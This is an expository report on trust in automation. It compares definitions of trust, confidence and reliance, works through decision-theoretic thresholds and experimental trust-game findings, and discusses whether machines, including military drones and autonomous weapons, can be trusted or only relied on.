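# Trust under uncertainty between people and machines: how confidence and trust shape the willingness to rely on automation

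## What do trust, confidence and reliance mean?

Trust in automation is a field of research on why people do or don't depend on machines that do part of their work, such as autopilots, navigation systems, armed drones and, more recently, programs that recommend decisions. The field developed within human factors, the branch of engineering concerned with how people use equipment. In 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might affect how people deal with machines, as it affects how they deal with each other. Later researchers drew on sociology, management studies and economics to define this trust and arrived at several incompatible definitions, so a reader who assumes the word always means the same thing will misread many studies.

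Suppose an American joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), who directs air strikes from the ground, is with a patrol under fire. A fighter with its pilot on board is overhead, and so is a Reaper, a drone whose crew sits at a distant ground station. If she believes that the drone can hit the target, she has confidence in it. If she accepts that a badly judged missile could kill her own people, even though she can neither check nor control what the crew will do, she is showing trust. If she tells an interviewer that she would call the drone rather than the fighter, she is expressing a willingness to rely on it. She actually relies on it only when she calls it in.

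The four often occur together, but none guarantees the next. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes an employee considering a possible mentor. The mentor's abilities are outstanding and his integrity is well known, but he has no particular attachment to her and might use what she tells him to benefit the company at her expense, so she may still keep her mistakes to herself. She has confidence in him but does not trust him. The controller could likewise be sure that the drone hits what its crew aims at and still be unwilling to have that crew fire close to her patrol.

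Trusting an option does not necessarily mean preferring it. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), written by a group that includes senior drone pilots, recommends a fighter for bringing down a building and a Reaper drone for hitting a single target in an alleyway. A controller who would accept the risk from either crew will still ask for the one with the right weapon. People can also be willing to rely on a machine but not end up using it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the field, mentions operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but do not have enough time to engage it.

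People can rely on a machine without trusting it, so usage figures do not necessarily reflect trust. Mayer and colleagues note that people cooperate with parties they do not trust when they lack alternatives, or when a powerful third party is ready to punish misconduct. When the fighter has left to refuel, for example, the controller calls the drone even if she does not trust it.

### What the main definitions make of trust

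Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals", held "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent may be a person or a machine. They distinguish trust from reliance using a framework by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In this framework, information and experience form a person's beliefs, and an attitude is the person's evaluation of those beliefs, feelings included. The attitude inclines the person towards an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Lee and See keep the two separate because workload, awareness of the situation and the operator's self-confidence also influence whether people use a machine. A researcher who counts every use as trust will attribute the effects of these other factors to trust.

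Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness is based on the expectation that the other party (the trustee) "will perform a particular action important to the trustor", the one who trusts. It holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" the trustee. Trust in this sense is closer to action than Lee and See's attitude, but someone can be willing to be vulnerable without having risked anything yet. Mayer and colleagues call the act itself "risk taking in relationship" and propose that it follows when the level of trust exceeds the risk that the trustor perceives in the situation.

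They also distinguish trust from gambling in general. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because the weather is not a party to whom he could make himself vulnerable. Their definition covers parties whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition, so whether it applies to machines is debatable.

Researchers on AI cite these two definitions most, and *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) tries to combine them. It renames Lee and See's attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and treats it as an input: people weigh how trustworthy a system seems against the risks of the situation, then form an intention to trust it or not. On this model, a driver can say that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour and still stay on her usual road without being inconsistent. The proposal is useful, though it slightly changes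 the model of Mayer and colleagues, in which people weigh the willingness itself, rather than perceived trustworthiness, against perceived risk, and the result is an action rather than an intention.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann draws a different distinction, which does not depend on how capable people think the trustee is. His essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000, first published in 1988) uses "confidence" for an expectation that people hold without considering alternatives. For example, they leave the house each morning without a weapon and take a Sunday walk without expecting a car to leave the road and hit them. His earlier book, *Trust and Power* (1979), places this kind of confidence in the background of daily life, where nobody decides to have it.

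Luhmann distinguishes trust from confidence by whether people would attribute a disappointment to their own decision. Someone who chooses to buy a used car or leave a babysitter alone in the apartment accepts that it may turn out badly. If it does, they regret their choice, whereas a person whose confidence fails blames something outside themselves. The distinction does not depend on how likely the disappointment is. Luhmann adds that trust arises only where the possible damage may be greater than the advantage sought, since ordinary calculation is otherwise enough.

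Confidence can therefore turn into trust even if the trustee does not change. Luhmann gives the example of an election, which may turn confidence in politicians into trust because voters now have a choice. Similarly, a controller who has only ever had drones overhead could have confidence in them, in Luhmann's sense, and would begin to trust or distrust them once a fighter became available.

The political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed JTACs and joint fires observers (JFOs), who help to direct strikes, about crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Their paper, *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), defines confidence as "the belief that an unmanned aircraft can effectively complete a mission" and trust as "the willingness to use" one to complete it. Unlike Luhmann's, this confidence is a judgment of ability. The definition of trust does not explicitly mention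 vulnerability, which Mayer and colleagues thought essential, although some of the survey's scenarios included it by placing friendly troops in danger.

That definition soon led to a dispute. The survey had asked which kind of aircraft respondents preferred, and Macdonald and Schneider took a preference for crewed aircraft to mean a lack of trust in drones. Anderson and colleagues replied that controllers had often chosen armed drones in combat, even when other aircraft were available, and so were plainly willing to use them. This reply seems right about the definition, since a person can be willing to use two things and still prefer one. It is weaker evidence of trust in any sense beyond willingness, because ordering a strike is an act of reliance and controllers may have had several reasons for it.

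In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) places trust at or near the far end of Lee and See's chain. He defines it as "the decision to use a technology", made because the user perceives that it "will reliably perform as expected". But the American officers in his experiment made no such decision. They read descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology and rated their trust on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. According to Wisniewski and colleagues, simply asking people how much they trust an AI measures how trustworthy it seems to them, which is an attitude. Lushenko's experiment therefore measured a different stage of the chain from the one he defines as trust.

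### Where the definitions cross

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study the military uses of AI, adapt Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They agree with him that trust is an active decision and that confidence need not involve one, but they separate the two mainly by where the expectation comes from. They describe trust as belief in a specific actor, often based on knowledge or shared experience, and confidence as an expectation that comes from laws, social norms and established benchmarks. Applied to AI, confidence is faith in the programmers, the testers and the whole evaluation process, and it may also come from reliability figures that the user could not have worked out alone. A user who studies such figures before deciding is surely weighing alternatives, so what Horowitz and Kahn call confidence could be trust by Luhmann's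 test.

Writers also differ on whether familiarity produces trust or confidence. Horowitz and Kahn hold that it generates trust. In an essay published by The Hedgehog Review (2001), confidence means that other people are predictable, through either familiarity or a system of sanctions. On this view, people need trust when they have neither, as with strangers.

| Source | What trust is | What confidence is |
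|---|---|---|
| Lee and See | An attitude towards an agent, under uncertainty and vulnerability | Nearest equivalent: beliefs about the agent, which underlie trust |
| Mayer and colleagues | A willingness to be vulnerable to another party | Follows Luhmann: an expectation without recognised risk |
| Luhmann | A choice made in awareness of risk | An expectation held without weighing alternatives |
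| Macdonald and Schneider | Willingness to use the aircraft | Belief that the aircraft can complete the mission |
| Horowitz and Kahn | An active decision to believe in a specific actor | An expectation resting on norms, testing and institutions |
| Lushenko | A decision to use, based on expected performance | Nearest equivalent: the expected performance itself |

Suppose an officer tells a researcher that she would use a certain targeting program because it has passed extensive tests. Under Macdonald and Schneider's definition, her answer expresses trust because she is willing to use the program. It also expresses trust under Lushenko's definition, because she expects the program to perform. Horowitz and Kahn would call it confidence, because her expectation rests on testing and not on her own experience with the program. Lee and See would call it an intention, which trust may have helped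 to form. Two studies can therefore report opposite results about "trust" even if they agree about every officer, and the only way to resolve the confusion is to check what the researchers asked or did.

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, received a recommendation from a decision aid (a person or program that recommends an answer which the user may accept or reject), and could then change their answer. The researchers measured trust with a set of statements about AI in general, such as whether it is exciting or sinister. They tried to produce confidence, rather than ask about it, by telling some participants that the aid had undergone extensive testing and training and others that both were still going on. They measured self-confidence by the number of aircraft a participant identified correctly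 in five practice rounds. Strictly, this measures skill, but participants saw their results as they went along, so it probably influenced what they believed about themselves. Participants relied on the aid if they changed their answer to match its recommendation.

### The usage from here on

In this report, confidence means the belief that a system can do the task, which is close to Macdonald and Schneider's sense. Luhmann's sense of confidence requires no judgment of ability, and the report names him whenever it uses that sense. Self-confidence is a person's belief that they can do the task themselves. Trust means accepting exposure to harm from an agent whose motives or future actions one cannot fully check or control. This definition is close to that of Mayer and colleagues, and to a 1999 definition by the psychologist Roderick Kramer, quoted by Lee and See, which stresses uncertainty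 about the motives and intentions of the people one depends on. Willingness to rely is a stated intention or preference to use a system, before any use. Reliance is the act of using it or following its advice.

Any such list leaves one case unclear. A controller with a single drone overhead is exposed to harm whether she likes it or not, and it is hard to say whether she accepts the exposure or merely endures it. Luhmann saw the same difficulty in a visit to the doctor, which a patient can regard as unavoidable dependence on medicine or as a risk freely taken. The answer depends on whether the person sees another option, even if it is only to go without, and usage records rarely show whether they do.

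People can rely on automation more or less than its performance warrants. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation misuse, and its neglect or underuse disuse. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

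Misuse and disuse describe conduct. Lee and See describe the attitude behind it in terms of calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust. Faults of attitude and conduct can occur separately. For example, a controller who greatly overestimates what drones can do but never has occasion to call one overtrusts them without misusing them.

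Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice when the user could have noticed the error. Horowitz and Kahn use the term more broadly, for any reliance beyond what an algorithm's reliability justifies, so in their usage it is nearly a synonym for misuse. Algorithm aversion means choosing human judgment over a machine's advice when the evidence favours the machine.

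## Why is trust needed when others' motives and actions are unknown?

The controller who calls in a drone has to decide before she knows what its crew will do, and once the crew has her request she can do little to change the result. Since the 1950s psychologists and sociologists have argued that people need trust because they are so often in this position. Put together, their argument has three premises:

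1. What happens to the trustor depends on what another agent does.
2. The trustor can neither observe the agent's motives nor control its actions.
3. The trustor has to act before she learns what the agent does.

If all three hold, she can neither make the outcome safe nor wait until it is certain. She can stay out and give up what she hoped to gain, or she can trust, which means going ahead on an expectation she knows may be wrong.

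In *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships*, Lewicki and Bunker list the psychologist Morton Deutsch's three conditions for a decision to trust: the future course of events is ambiguous, the outcome depends on how others behave, and the possible harm is greater than the possible benefit. Deutsch's 1958 definition already included the last condition, since it held that a person who trusts acts on an expectation and stands to lose more if it fails than she gains if it holds.

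The other two premises come more from sociology. Diego Gambetta's essay *Can We Trust Trust?* (1988) describes trust as the probability one person assigns to another person doing something, when she can't yet monitor it and it affects what she should do. Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), observed that nobody would need to trust a person whose activities were always visible and whose thoughts were transparent.

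In *Trust and Power*, Luhmann argues that people cannot do without trust altogether, because they would face a world in which anything might happen, and nobody could endure that. Even milder distrust, he writes, makes people withdraw from risky activities. They see the doctor late, or they put their money into apartment buildings rather than industry, as he says wealthy Brazilians did.

People need trust only when they lack both full knowledge and full control. If the controller knew exactly where the missile would land, she could plan around it, even if the news was bad. If she could steer it herself, the crew's intentions would not matter. Giddens thought that people need trust because they lack information, not because they lack power. He was right that powerlessness alone is not enough, since a prisoner who knows precisely what the guard will do next has no power but does not need trust.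 But a lack of information is not enough either, because someone with full control can do without it.

A person with no information cannot trust, because she has nothing on which to base an expectation. If she hands her savings to someone picked blindly from a directory, she is gambling. For this reason, the sociologist Georg Simmel placed trust between complete knowledge and complete ignorance. Frederiksen reports that Simmel thought trust was partly "weak inductive knowledge", the assumption that life will go on much as it has before. Simmel also saw an almost religious element in trust that does not come from evidence.

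### Three hard cases

Suppose a woman lends money to a friend and an insurer has agreed to cover any default. She will get her money back whether or not he repays it, so she does not need to trust him to repay. She may still be hurt if he doesn't, because she also cares about how he treats her. The first premise still holds here as long as "what happens to the trustor" includes more than money.

The second premise, that others' motives are unknown, is harder to apply to marriage. A woman who has lived with her husband for thirty years knows his motives about as well as anyone can know another person's, yet most people would say she trusts him. The essay in The Hedgehog Review reserves trust for cases where the other person is "unknowable", which implies that she has confidence in him instead. That is consistent, but it excludes the relationship in which people most often speak of trust. A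 better answer is that she has seen how he behaves in the circumstances they have met so far, but not how he would manage her affairs if she were too ill to check them. The premise requires only that she be unable to verify his motives completely.

A person can trust someone she is able to check on, as long as she acts without having checked. If she could read the messages on the other person's phone but chooses not to, most people would count this as a sign of trust. Mayer and colleagues' definition allows for this, since their trustor is willing to be vulnerable whether or not she could monitor the other party.

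The third premise is about what each person knows when they act, and the order of moves matters only because it usually determines this. The premise can therefore apply even when nobody acts first. FORRT's *Trust*, an online definition of the term, points out that Deutsch himself studied trust with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate and each is tempted to exploit the other. Each has to commit without knowing the other's choice, and it would make no logical difference if one of them had chosen the day before and kept the choice secret.

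### What the other wants and what the other will do

A trustor may be unsure of what the other agent wants or what it will do, and motives don't always match actions. A babysitter may care about the child but freeze in an emergency. A builder may be willing to cheat but still finish on time because the contract has a penalty clause. Luhmann cites the sociologist Bernard Barber, who separated expectations about a person's technical competence from expectations about their duty to put others' interests before their own. The babysitter who freezes fails to meet the first kind of expectation but hasn't betrayed anyone, because only failing to meet the second kind is betrayal.

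In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin argued that we trust people whose interests include ours. A shopkeeper who wants a customer to come back next year has his own motive for caring whether she is satisfied today. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest", and it requires more than wanting the same thing. Two strangers on an aeroplane both want it to land safely, but neither takes the other's wishes into account. On this view, trust is also limited to particular matters, so the customer may trust the shopkeeper to weigh the flour honestly but not to keep a secret.

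But if the shopkeeper's interest is strong enough to determine what he does, the customer seems to face no risk. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue similarly in *Trust versus Rationality* that when one person can force another to be trustworthy, the situation can hardly be called trust. Hardin can fairly reply that the customer must still judge how much the shopkeeper values her custom, and she may judge wrongly. His account has more difficulty explaining trust between strangers who will never meet again, since they have no relationship to protect.

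### How good must the odds be?

Let G be what the trustor gains if the trustee honours her trust and L what she loses if the trustee betrays it, both compared with staying out. If p is the probability that the trustee honours it, her expected gain is pG − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when

p > L / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 90, p must exceed 0.9 for her to gain on average. At exactly 0.9, ten such decisions would bring her an average of nine gains of 10 and one loss of 90, so she would break even.

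Deutsch's condition that the harm should exceed the benefit puts the threshold above one half, so the trustor needs to think that the other is more likely than not to act as hoped. The formula gives little support for Luhmann's view that trust begins only above that point, since the same calculation applies whether the threshold is above or below one half, and people can regret a betrayal in either case. It seems better to treat a large L as something that makes trust more demanding than as a requirement for trust.

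The chance of a good outcome, p, also depends on both what the trustee wants and what they do. Suppose a parent is 95% sure that a babysitter means well. A well-meaning babysitter would cope with the evening 90% of the time, and one who did not care would do so 20% of the time. Then p is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.865. If the threshold is 0.9, the parent should stay at home despite her high opinion of the babysitter's motives. A first-aid course that raised a well-meaning babysitter's chance of coping from 90% to 95% would raise p to about 0.91, which is high enough for the parent to go out.

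Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object to reducing trust to a single number. They describe it as a structure of beliefs and goals that requires the trustor to have a theory of the trustee's mind. The babysitter example supports them, because two candidates could both score 0.865, one because her motives are doubtful and the other because she lacks skill, and a first-aid course would help only the second. But their objection is to the number as a description of trust, and someone who has to decide tonight still needs to know whether the odds, however she estimated them, are good enough.

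Others doubt that people think in odds. *Can We See It?*, a textbook chapter on representing trust in computers, remarks that people in a trusting relationship do not flip a coin each morning before they act. Frederiksen, in *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, concludes from interviews that trust and risk are different ways of managing uncertainty, not parts of one decision. The coin objection is weak, because p measures the wife's uncertainty about her husband and does not imply that he behaves at random. The interviews are a stronger objection, because they suggest that the threshold identifies when trust would be worthwhile but is a poor guide to how people think when they trust.

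**Choosing between two agents.** Often the question is which of two agents to depend on. If G and L are the same for both, and their chances of success are p₁ and p₂, the expected gains are p₁(G + L) − L and p₂(G + L) − L. The second term cancels, and the advantage of the first agent is

(p₁ − p₂)(G + L).

If the gain from success (G) and the loss from failure (L) add up to 100, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time is worth 3 more on average than one that succeeds 92% of the time. Larger stakes increase this difference but cannot reverse it. So a controller who thinks a drone and a fighter are equally likely to succeed, with the same gain and the same loss, has no reason in this calculation to prefer either. If she still prefers the fighter, she may believe its chances are better after all, or she may count a loss as worse when the drone causes it.

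Comparing the two is not enough to decide whether to use either one. With a threshold of 0.9, chances of 0.85 and 0.80 are both too low, and she should decline both if she can. If her patrol is under fire and must have air support, the threshold no longer applies and she only has to compare the two.

### Trust between states

Governments face the same problem with each other, usually with a great deal to lose and no court to enforce a promise. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) treats trust between states as a belief about the other side's preferences. A trustworthy state, in his sense, prefers to cooperate as long as the other side does, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit a partner that cooperates. Neither side knows which type it faces, so each cooperates only if it thinks the other is likely enough to be trustworthy, given what it would lose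 by being wrong.

Promises do little to change this belief, because both types can make them without giving anything up. Kydd's answer is the costly signal, a step that an untrustworthy state would not take. A state waiting for a chance to attack would lose something it valued by disbanding the divisions it meant to use. The concession has to be big enough to deter an untrustworthy state, but small enough that a trustworthy state, which is itself afraid of the other side, would still risk making it.

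The effect on belief follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that a trustworthy rival would make a certain troop cut with probability 0.9 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.1. After seeing the cut, the government should raise its probability that the rival is trustworthy from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The cut is evidence of trustworthiness only because an untrustworthy rival would lose more by making it, and so is less likely to do so. If both types were equally likely to make the cut, the probability would stay at 0.5, however much the rival gave up.

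Kydd applied the model to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev accepted lopsided cuts in medium-range missiles, announced the removal of half a million troops and withdrew the Soviet army from Afghanistan. Signals like these are evidence of what a government wants, but much weaker evidence of whether it can prevent an accidental launch or what its successor will want.

Aaron Hoffman's *A Conceptualization of Trust in International Relations* (2002) defines trust as a willingness to place one's interests under the control of others, in the belief that they will not use their discretion to do harm. By this definition, cooperation is poor evidence of trust, because two states can cooperate while leaving each other very little discretion, as when they sign an arms treaty and station many inspectors at each other's bases. To judge whether the states trust each other, Hoffman would look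 at how much freedom their agreements leave them and at their leaders' reasons for signing.

### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, studied this problem with an experiment that economists still use to measure trust. They ruled out repeated play, contracts and threats of punishment, which removed most of the reasons Hardin gives for trusting anyone.

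Two anonymous players each receive $10. The first may send any part of hers to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever she sends. The second player then decides how much to return. A second player who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing. But if she sent all $10 and the second player returned half of the $30, she would have $15 instead of $10, and the second player would keep $15 on top of the original $10.

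Thirty of the 32 first players sent money, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary of the experiment. They sent $5.16 on average, and five of them sent everything. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing and 12 returned more than their partner had sent. On average, the first players got back about 50 cents less than they sent, but those who sent $5 got back an average of $7.17, and those who sent $10 roughly broke even.

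Berg and her colleagues then showed a report of these results to 28 new pairs. The first players sent an average of $5.36, hardly more than before, but got back $6.46, so trusting was now profitable on average. The increase in what they got back was significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015), in *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, repeated the experiment in Montreal and California with five successive groups, showing each group after the first the results of the previous one. They used entropy, a measure of how spread out choices are, to test how far behaviour converged. In the original data, the report had made the amounts sent noticeably more uniform, but the effects in the new groups were weaker and more mixed.

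Researchers have long disputed what the money sent by first players measures. Some suspected that these players had not thought the game through. Andreas Ortmann and his colleagues tested this in 2000 with a questionnaire that prompted players to reason strategically, but Jiang and colleagues report that it made no real difference to the amounts sent. Players may also send money for reasons other than an expected return, and some of it may be a gift. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that first players have lost money on average in many repetitions of the game, so if they see sending money purely as an investment, they keep making bad ones.

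Sending money in the trust game may also reflect a taste for risk, which Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), in *Distinguishing trust from risk*, set out to separate from trust. There is little evidence that this taste explains much. Two studies compared the amounts players sent with their choices between lotteries, and neither found a connection. The trust game shows fairly clearly that people make themselves vulnerable to strangers, but much less clearly how much of this comes from a belief that the stranger will be fair.

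### Betrayal aversion

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, asked whether trusting a person is the same as taking a bet with the same odds. Their 145 student participants each played one of three games. In each game, a decision maker could take a sure $10 or take a risk and receive either $15 or $8.

In the first game, a lottery decided the result. The second game also used a lottery, but a passive second person was paid too, receiving $15 if the decision maker got $15 and $22 if the decision maker got $8. The third was a trust game with the same payments, but the second person chose between those two outcomes and could gain $7 by betraying the decision maker.

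Decision makers stated the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would give up the sure $10. If the true probability, which they did not know, was at least that high, they took the risk. Otherwise they received $10. Nobody could gain by misstating the figure. They stood to gain $5 or lose $2 by taking the risk, so someone interested only in average winnings would answer 2/7, or about 0.29. Almost exactly the same share of second players, nine out of 31, proved trustworthy.

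| What decided the outcome | Decision makers | Mean probability required | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, no second person | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Lottery, second person also paid | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Choice of the second person | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The last two rows matter most because the payments to both people are identical and only the source of the uncertainty differs. Decision makers wanted much better odds when a person would decide. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap to a dislike of being betrayed, beyond the lost money. The threshold formula gives a rough idea of its size. If someone indifferent to risk requires a probability of 0.54 to try for a gain of $5, the loss feels to them like about $5.90. If they require only 0.32, it feels like about $2.35. The actual loss was $2 in both cases.

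Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, extended the experiment to Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, with 688 new participants. They found the effect across the whole sample. It was statistically significant in four of the six individual countries, including the United States in the count, and strongest in Oman.

The gap is well established in this design, but its cause is less certain. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concede that their data cannot rule out other explanations. People may dislike giving up control, having to judge a stranger's character, or owing their winnings to someone's kindness. To support betrayal as the explanation, they cite experiments in which employers pay to punish workers who took a high wage and then shirked. Those experiments show that betrayal angers people, but not that the prospect of this anger, rather than the loss of control, made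 Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants ask for better odds.

The stakes were also unusual for a study of trust. Deutsch and Luhmann both held that the possible harm should be greater than the benefit, but here people could lose $2 or gain $5. These experiments don't show whether the extra aversion to betrayal grows with the possible loss or stays equivalent to a few dollars, which matters greatly to someone whose life is at stake.

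The more serious challenge comes from research in which people trust too much. Dunning and colleagues describe two studies where participants could keep $5 or give it to a stranger, who would then have $20 and could return $10 or nothing. On average, participants put the chance of a return at 45% in the first study and 59% in the second. To enter a lottery with the same prizes, they required a 62% and 75% chance of winning. By their own figures, only 30% should have trusted the stranger, but 64% did in the first study and 56% in the second. Most of the strangers, 79% and 90%, were willing to return the money.

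Dunning and colleagues attribute this to a norm under which people feel they ought to trust, because refusing would call the other person's character into question. They presented the same payments to 121 students, and later to another 97, both as a trust game and as a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which both players chose at once. The two games are logically alike, yet 63% of the first group and 56% of the second trusted in the trust game, while only 31% and 36% cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. The students were somewhat more hopeful about their partners in the trust game, but not enough to account for the difference. Other respondents likened the prisoner's dilemma to poker or roulette, and the trust game to doing someone a favour.

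The two lines of research may conflict less than they seem to. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked participants what percentage chance of a good outcome they would need before trusting, and naming a high figure insults no particular stranger. In Dunning's studies, each participant had to decide whether to trust one person. Dread of betrayal could therefore raise the odds people say they need, while the wish not to offend leads many of them to trust at worse odds. If so, the probability someone demands in advance is an unreliable guide to what they will do when a person is waiting for their answer.

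## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

People seem to dread betrayal more than the loss it brings, and it is hard to see how a machine could betray anyone. Many philosophers conclude that nobody can trust a machine in the full sense. They accept that people depend on machines, sometimes for their lives, but call this reliance. They use the word for any dependence on something behaving as expected, not only for the act of using it.

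The distinction between trust and reliance comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). One of her examples is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not keep his hours for their sake. Baier thought that trusting people means relying on their good will, not only on their habits or fears. A shopper who learns that someone has poisoned food in the local shop may have no choice but to keep buying there. She can rely on the new security guards to frighten the poisoner off, but she trusts the shopkeeper only if she thinks he wants his customers to come to no harm.

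Trust may not require good will. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, reports Onora O'Neill's objection that a patient can trust a doctor simply for being professional. Katherine Hawley replaces good will with commitment. On her account, to trust someone is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. She also uses commitment to explain distrust and betrayal, according to Lewendon-Evans's review of her 2019 book, *How To Be Trustworthy*. Machines no more qualify for trust on this account than on Baier's. A navigation system has not committed to anything, so even a driver who leaves it switched off does not distrust it.

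The case against trusting machines then runs as follows:

1. Trust always exposes the trustor to betrayal.
2. Only something with motives or commitments can betray anyone.
3. Machines have neither.

If all three are true, people can only rely on machines. But Baier did not quite assert the first. She wrote that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a philosophy paper, argues that most later writers overlooked the possibility of being let down without being betrayed. A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post feels let down if the defender fails, but hardly betrayed. An author who misses a journal's deadline lets the editor down, but one who sends the promised paper to a rival may have betrayed her, because their arrangement called for some loyalty. Cogley similarly connects feeling betrayed with the sense that an important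 relationship has been ruptured, which people who are merely disappointed do not have.

So a machine's inability to betray anyone does not by itself rule out trusting it. To be trusted, though, it must still be able to let people down, and the goalkeeper's case suggests it may not be. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* defines trust as making oneself reliant on someone within a joint enterprise. The goalkeeper can blame the defender for not doing his part, but if the goalpost falls over, she can only blame whoever put it up.

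### Trusting a rope

Nguyen agrees that it makes no sense to criticise an object morally, but he thinks people still trust objects. He describes a form of trust he calls an unquestioning attitude, which means relying on something without stopping to ask whether it will work. Most people trust the ground this way and think about other things as they walk. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, they test each step. They still rely on the ground to hold their weight, but they no longer trust it. Because the attitude is a general disposition not to question, it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt.

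He also holds that objects can betray people in a sense. Climbers react to a bad rope with something sharper than disappointment, and earthquake survivors write about no longer trusting the ground. He thinks this is because when people stop questioning a thing, they make it part of their own activity, much like a limb, so a rope that snaps feels like a hand that shakes or a memory that fails.

These examples show that people are shocked when something they never questioned fails. It is less clear that the shock amounts to betrayal, since a missing stair can badly startle a person without making them resent it. Nguyen claims only that the two reactions are related.

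Nguyen's account is most useful for describing how people behave around machines that usually work. The crew of the Royal Majesty, whose ship drifted off course for a day, seem to have trusted their navigation system in this way, without questioning it. But this attitude is close to confidence in Luhmann's sense, and people can accept a risk without it. A controller who makes the drone's crew read back the coordinates twice is questioning them, so on Nguyen's account she trusts them little or not at all, even though she is risking her life by relying on them.

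In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) treats trust in objects as more basic still. Drawing on Wittgenstein, she describes this trust as a stance towards people, our surroundings and our own senses that comes before justified belief, because nobody could begin to gather evidence without it. This may well be true of our trust in the ground and in our eyesight. It is less helpful for a new targeting program, because an officer can decline to use the program until she has seen the evidence.

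### The makers and the purpose

Another reply is that we trust the people behind a machine rather than the machine itself. Nguyen discusses Sanford Goldberg's suggestion that when a phone fails, its owner really feels let down by the company that made it. The suggestion works well when a person directly controls the machine, as a remote pilot controls a drone, or when the makers promised something specific.

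Nguyen has two objections. First, a climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope is asking about that rope and its years of wear, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't answer that question. Second, the makers of some machine-learning systems do not understand how their products work, so the products may do things that no maker intended. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because what the climber needs to know beyond the maker's intentions is how strong the rope is, and someone who thinks that objects deserve only reliance, not trust, would expect that.

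People can also rely on a product while distrusting the company that runs it. Devitt (2018) gives the example of online services whose users know their data may be shared for corporate interests. The service does what they want, but they doubt it exists for their benefit.

Lee and See's review of trust in automation sorts the information on which people base their trust into three kinds: performance, process and purpose. It relates these to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues look for in a person.

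| Basis of trust | What it concerns | Counterpart in a person | What a controller might ask about a targeting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the automation does, now and in the past | Ability | How often has it picked out the right target? |
| Process | How it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Integrity | Can it tell vehicles apart in this terrain? |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether this use is one they intended | Benevolence | Did they build it for strikes this close to friendly troops? |

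In trust in machines, purpose takes the place of motive. The employee who hid her mistakes from her mentor was worried about his motives, not his ability or honesty. An autopilot has no motives, but its designers built it for a purpose, and the pilot can ask whether that purpose covers what she is about to do. If she uses it in conditions it wasn't designed for, it may fail her even though nobody meant her any harm.

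The substitution depends on designers' intentions determining what the machine does. This becomes doubtful with autonomous weapons, which Roff and Danks (2018) consider in *Trust but Verify*. Their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, describe such a weapon as a machine that can select and attack targets without human intervention, respond to changes in its surroundings and plan beyond its immediate goal.

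Roff and Danks distinguish two kinds of trust. One depends only on judging that the trustee is predictable or reliable, and it suits all artefacts. The other depends on knowing the trustee's values, beliefs and dispositions, which lets a soldier guess what a comrade will do in a situation new to both of them. An autonomous weapon is useful because it does different things in different circumstances, so its past behaviour is a poorer guide to its future behaviour than a rifle's is. Roff and Danks conclude that soldiers would need the deeper kind of trust, and they doubt that the way armed forces buy weapons and train with them allows it to develop.

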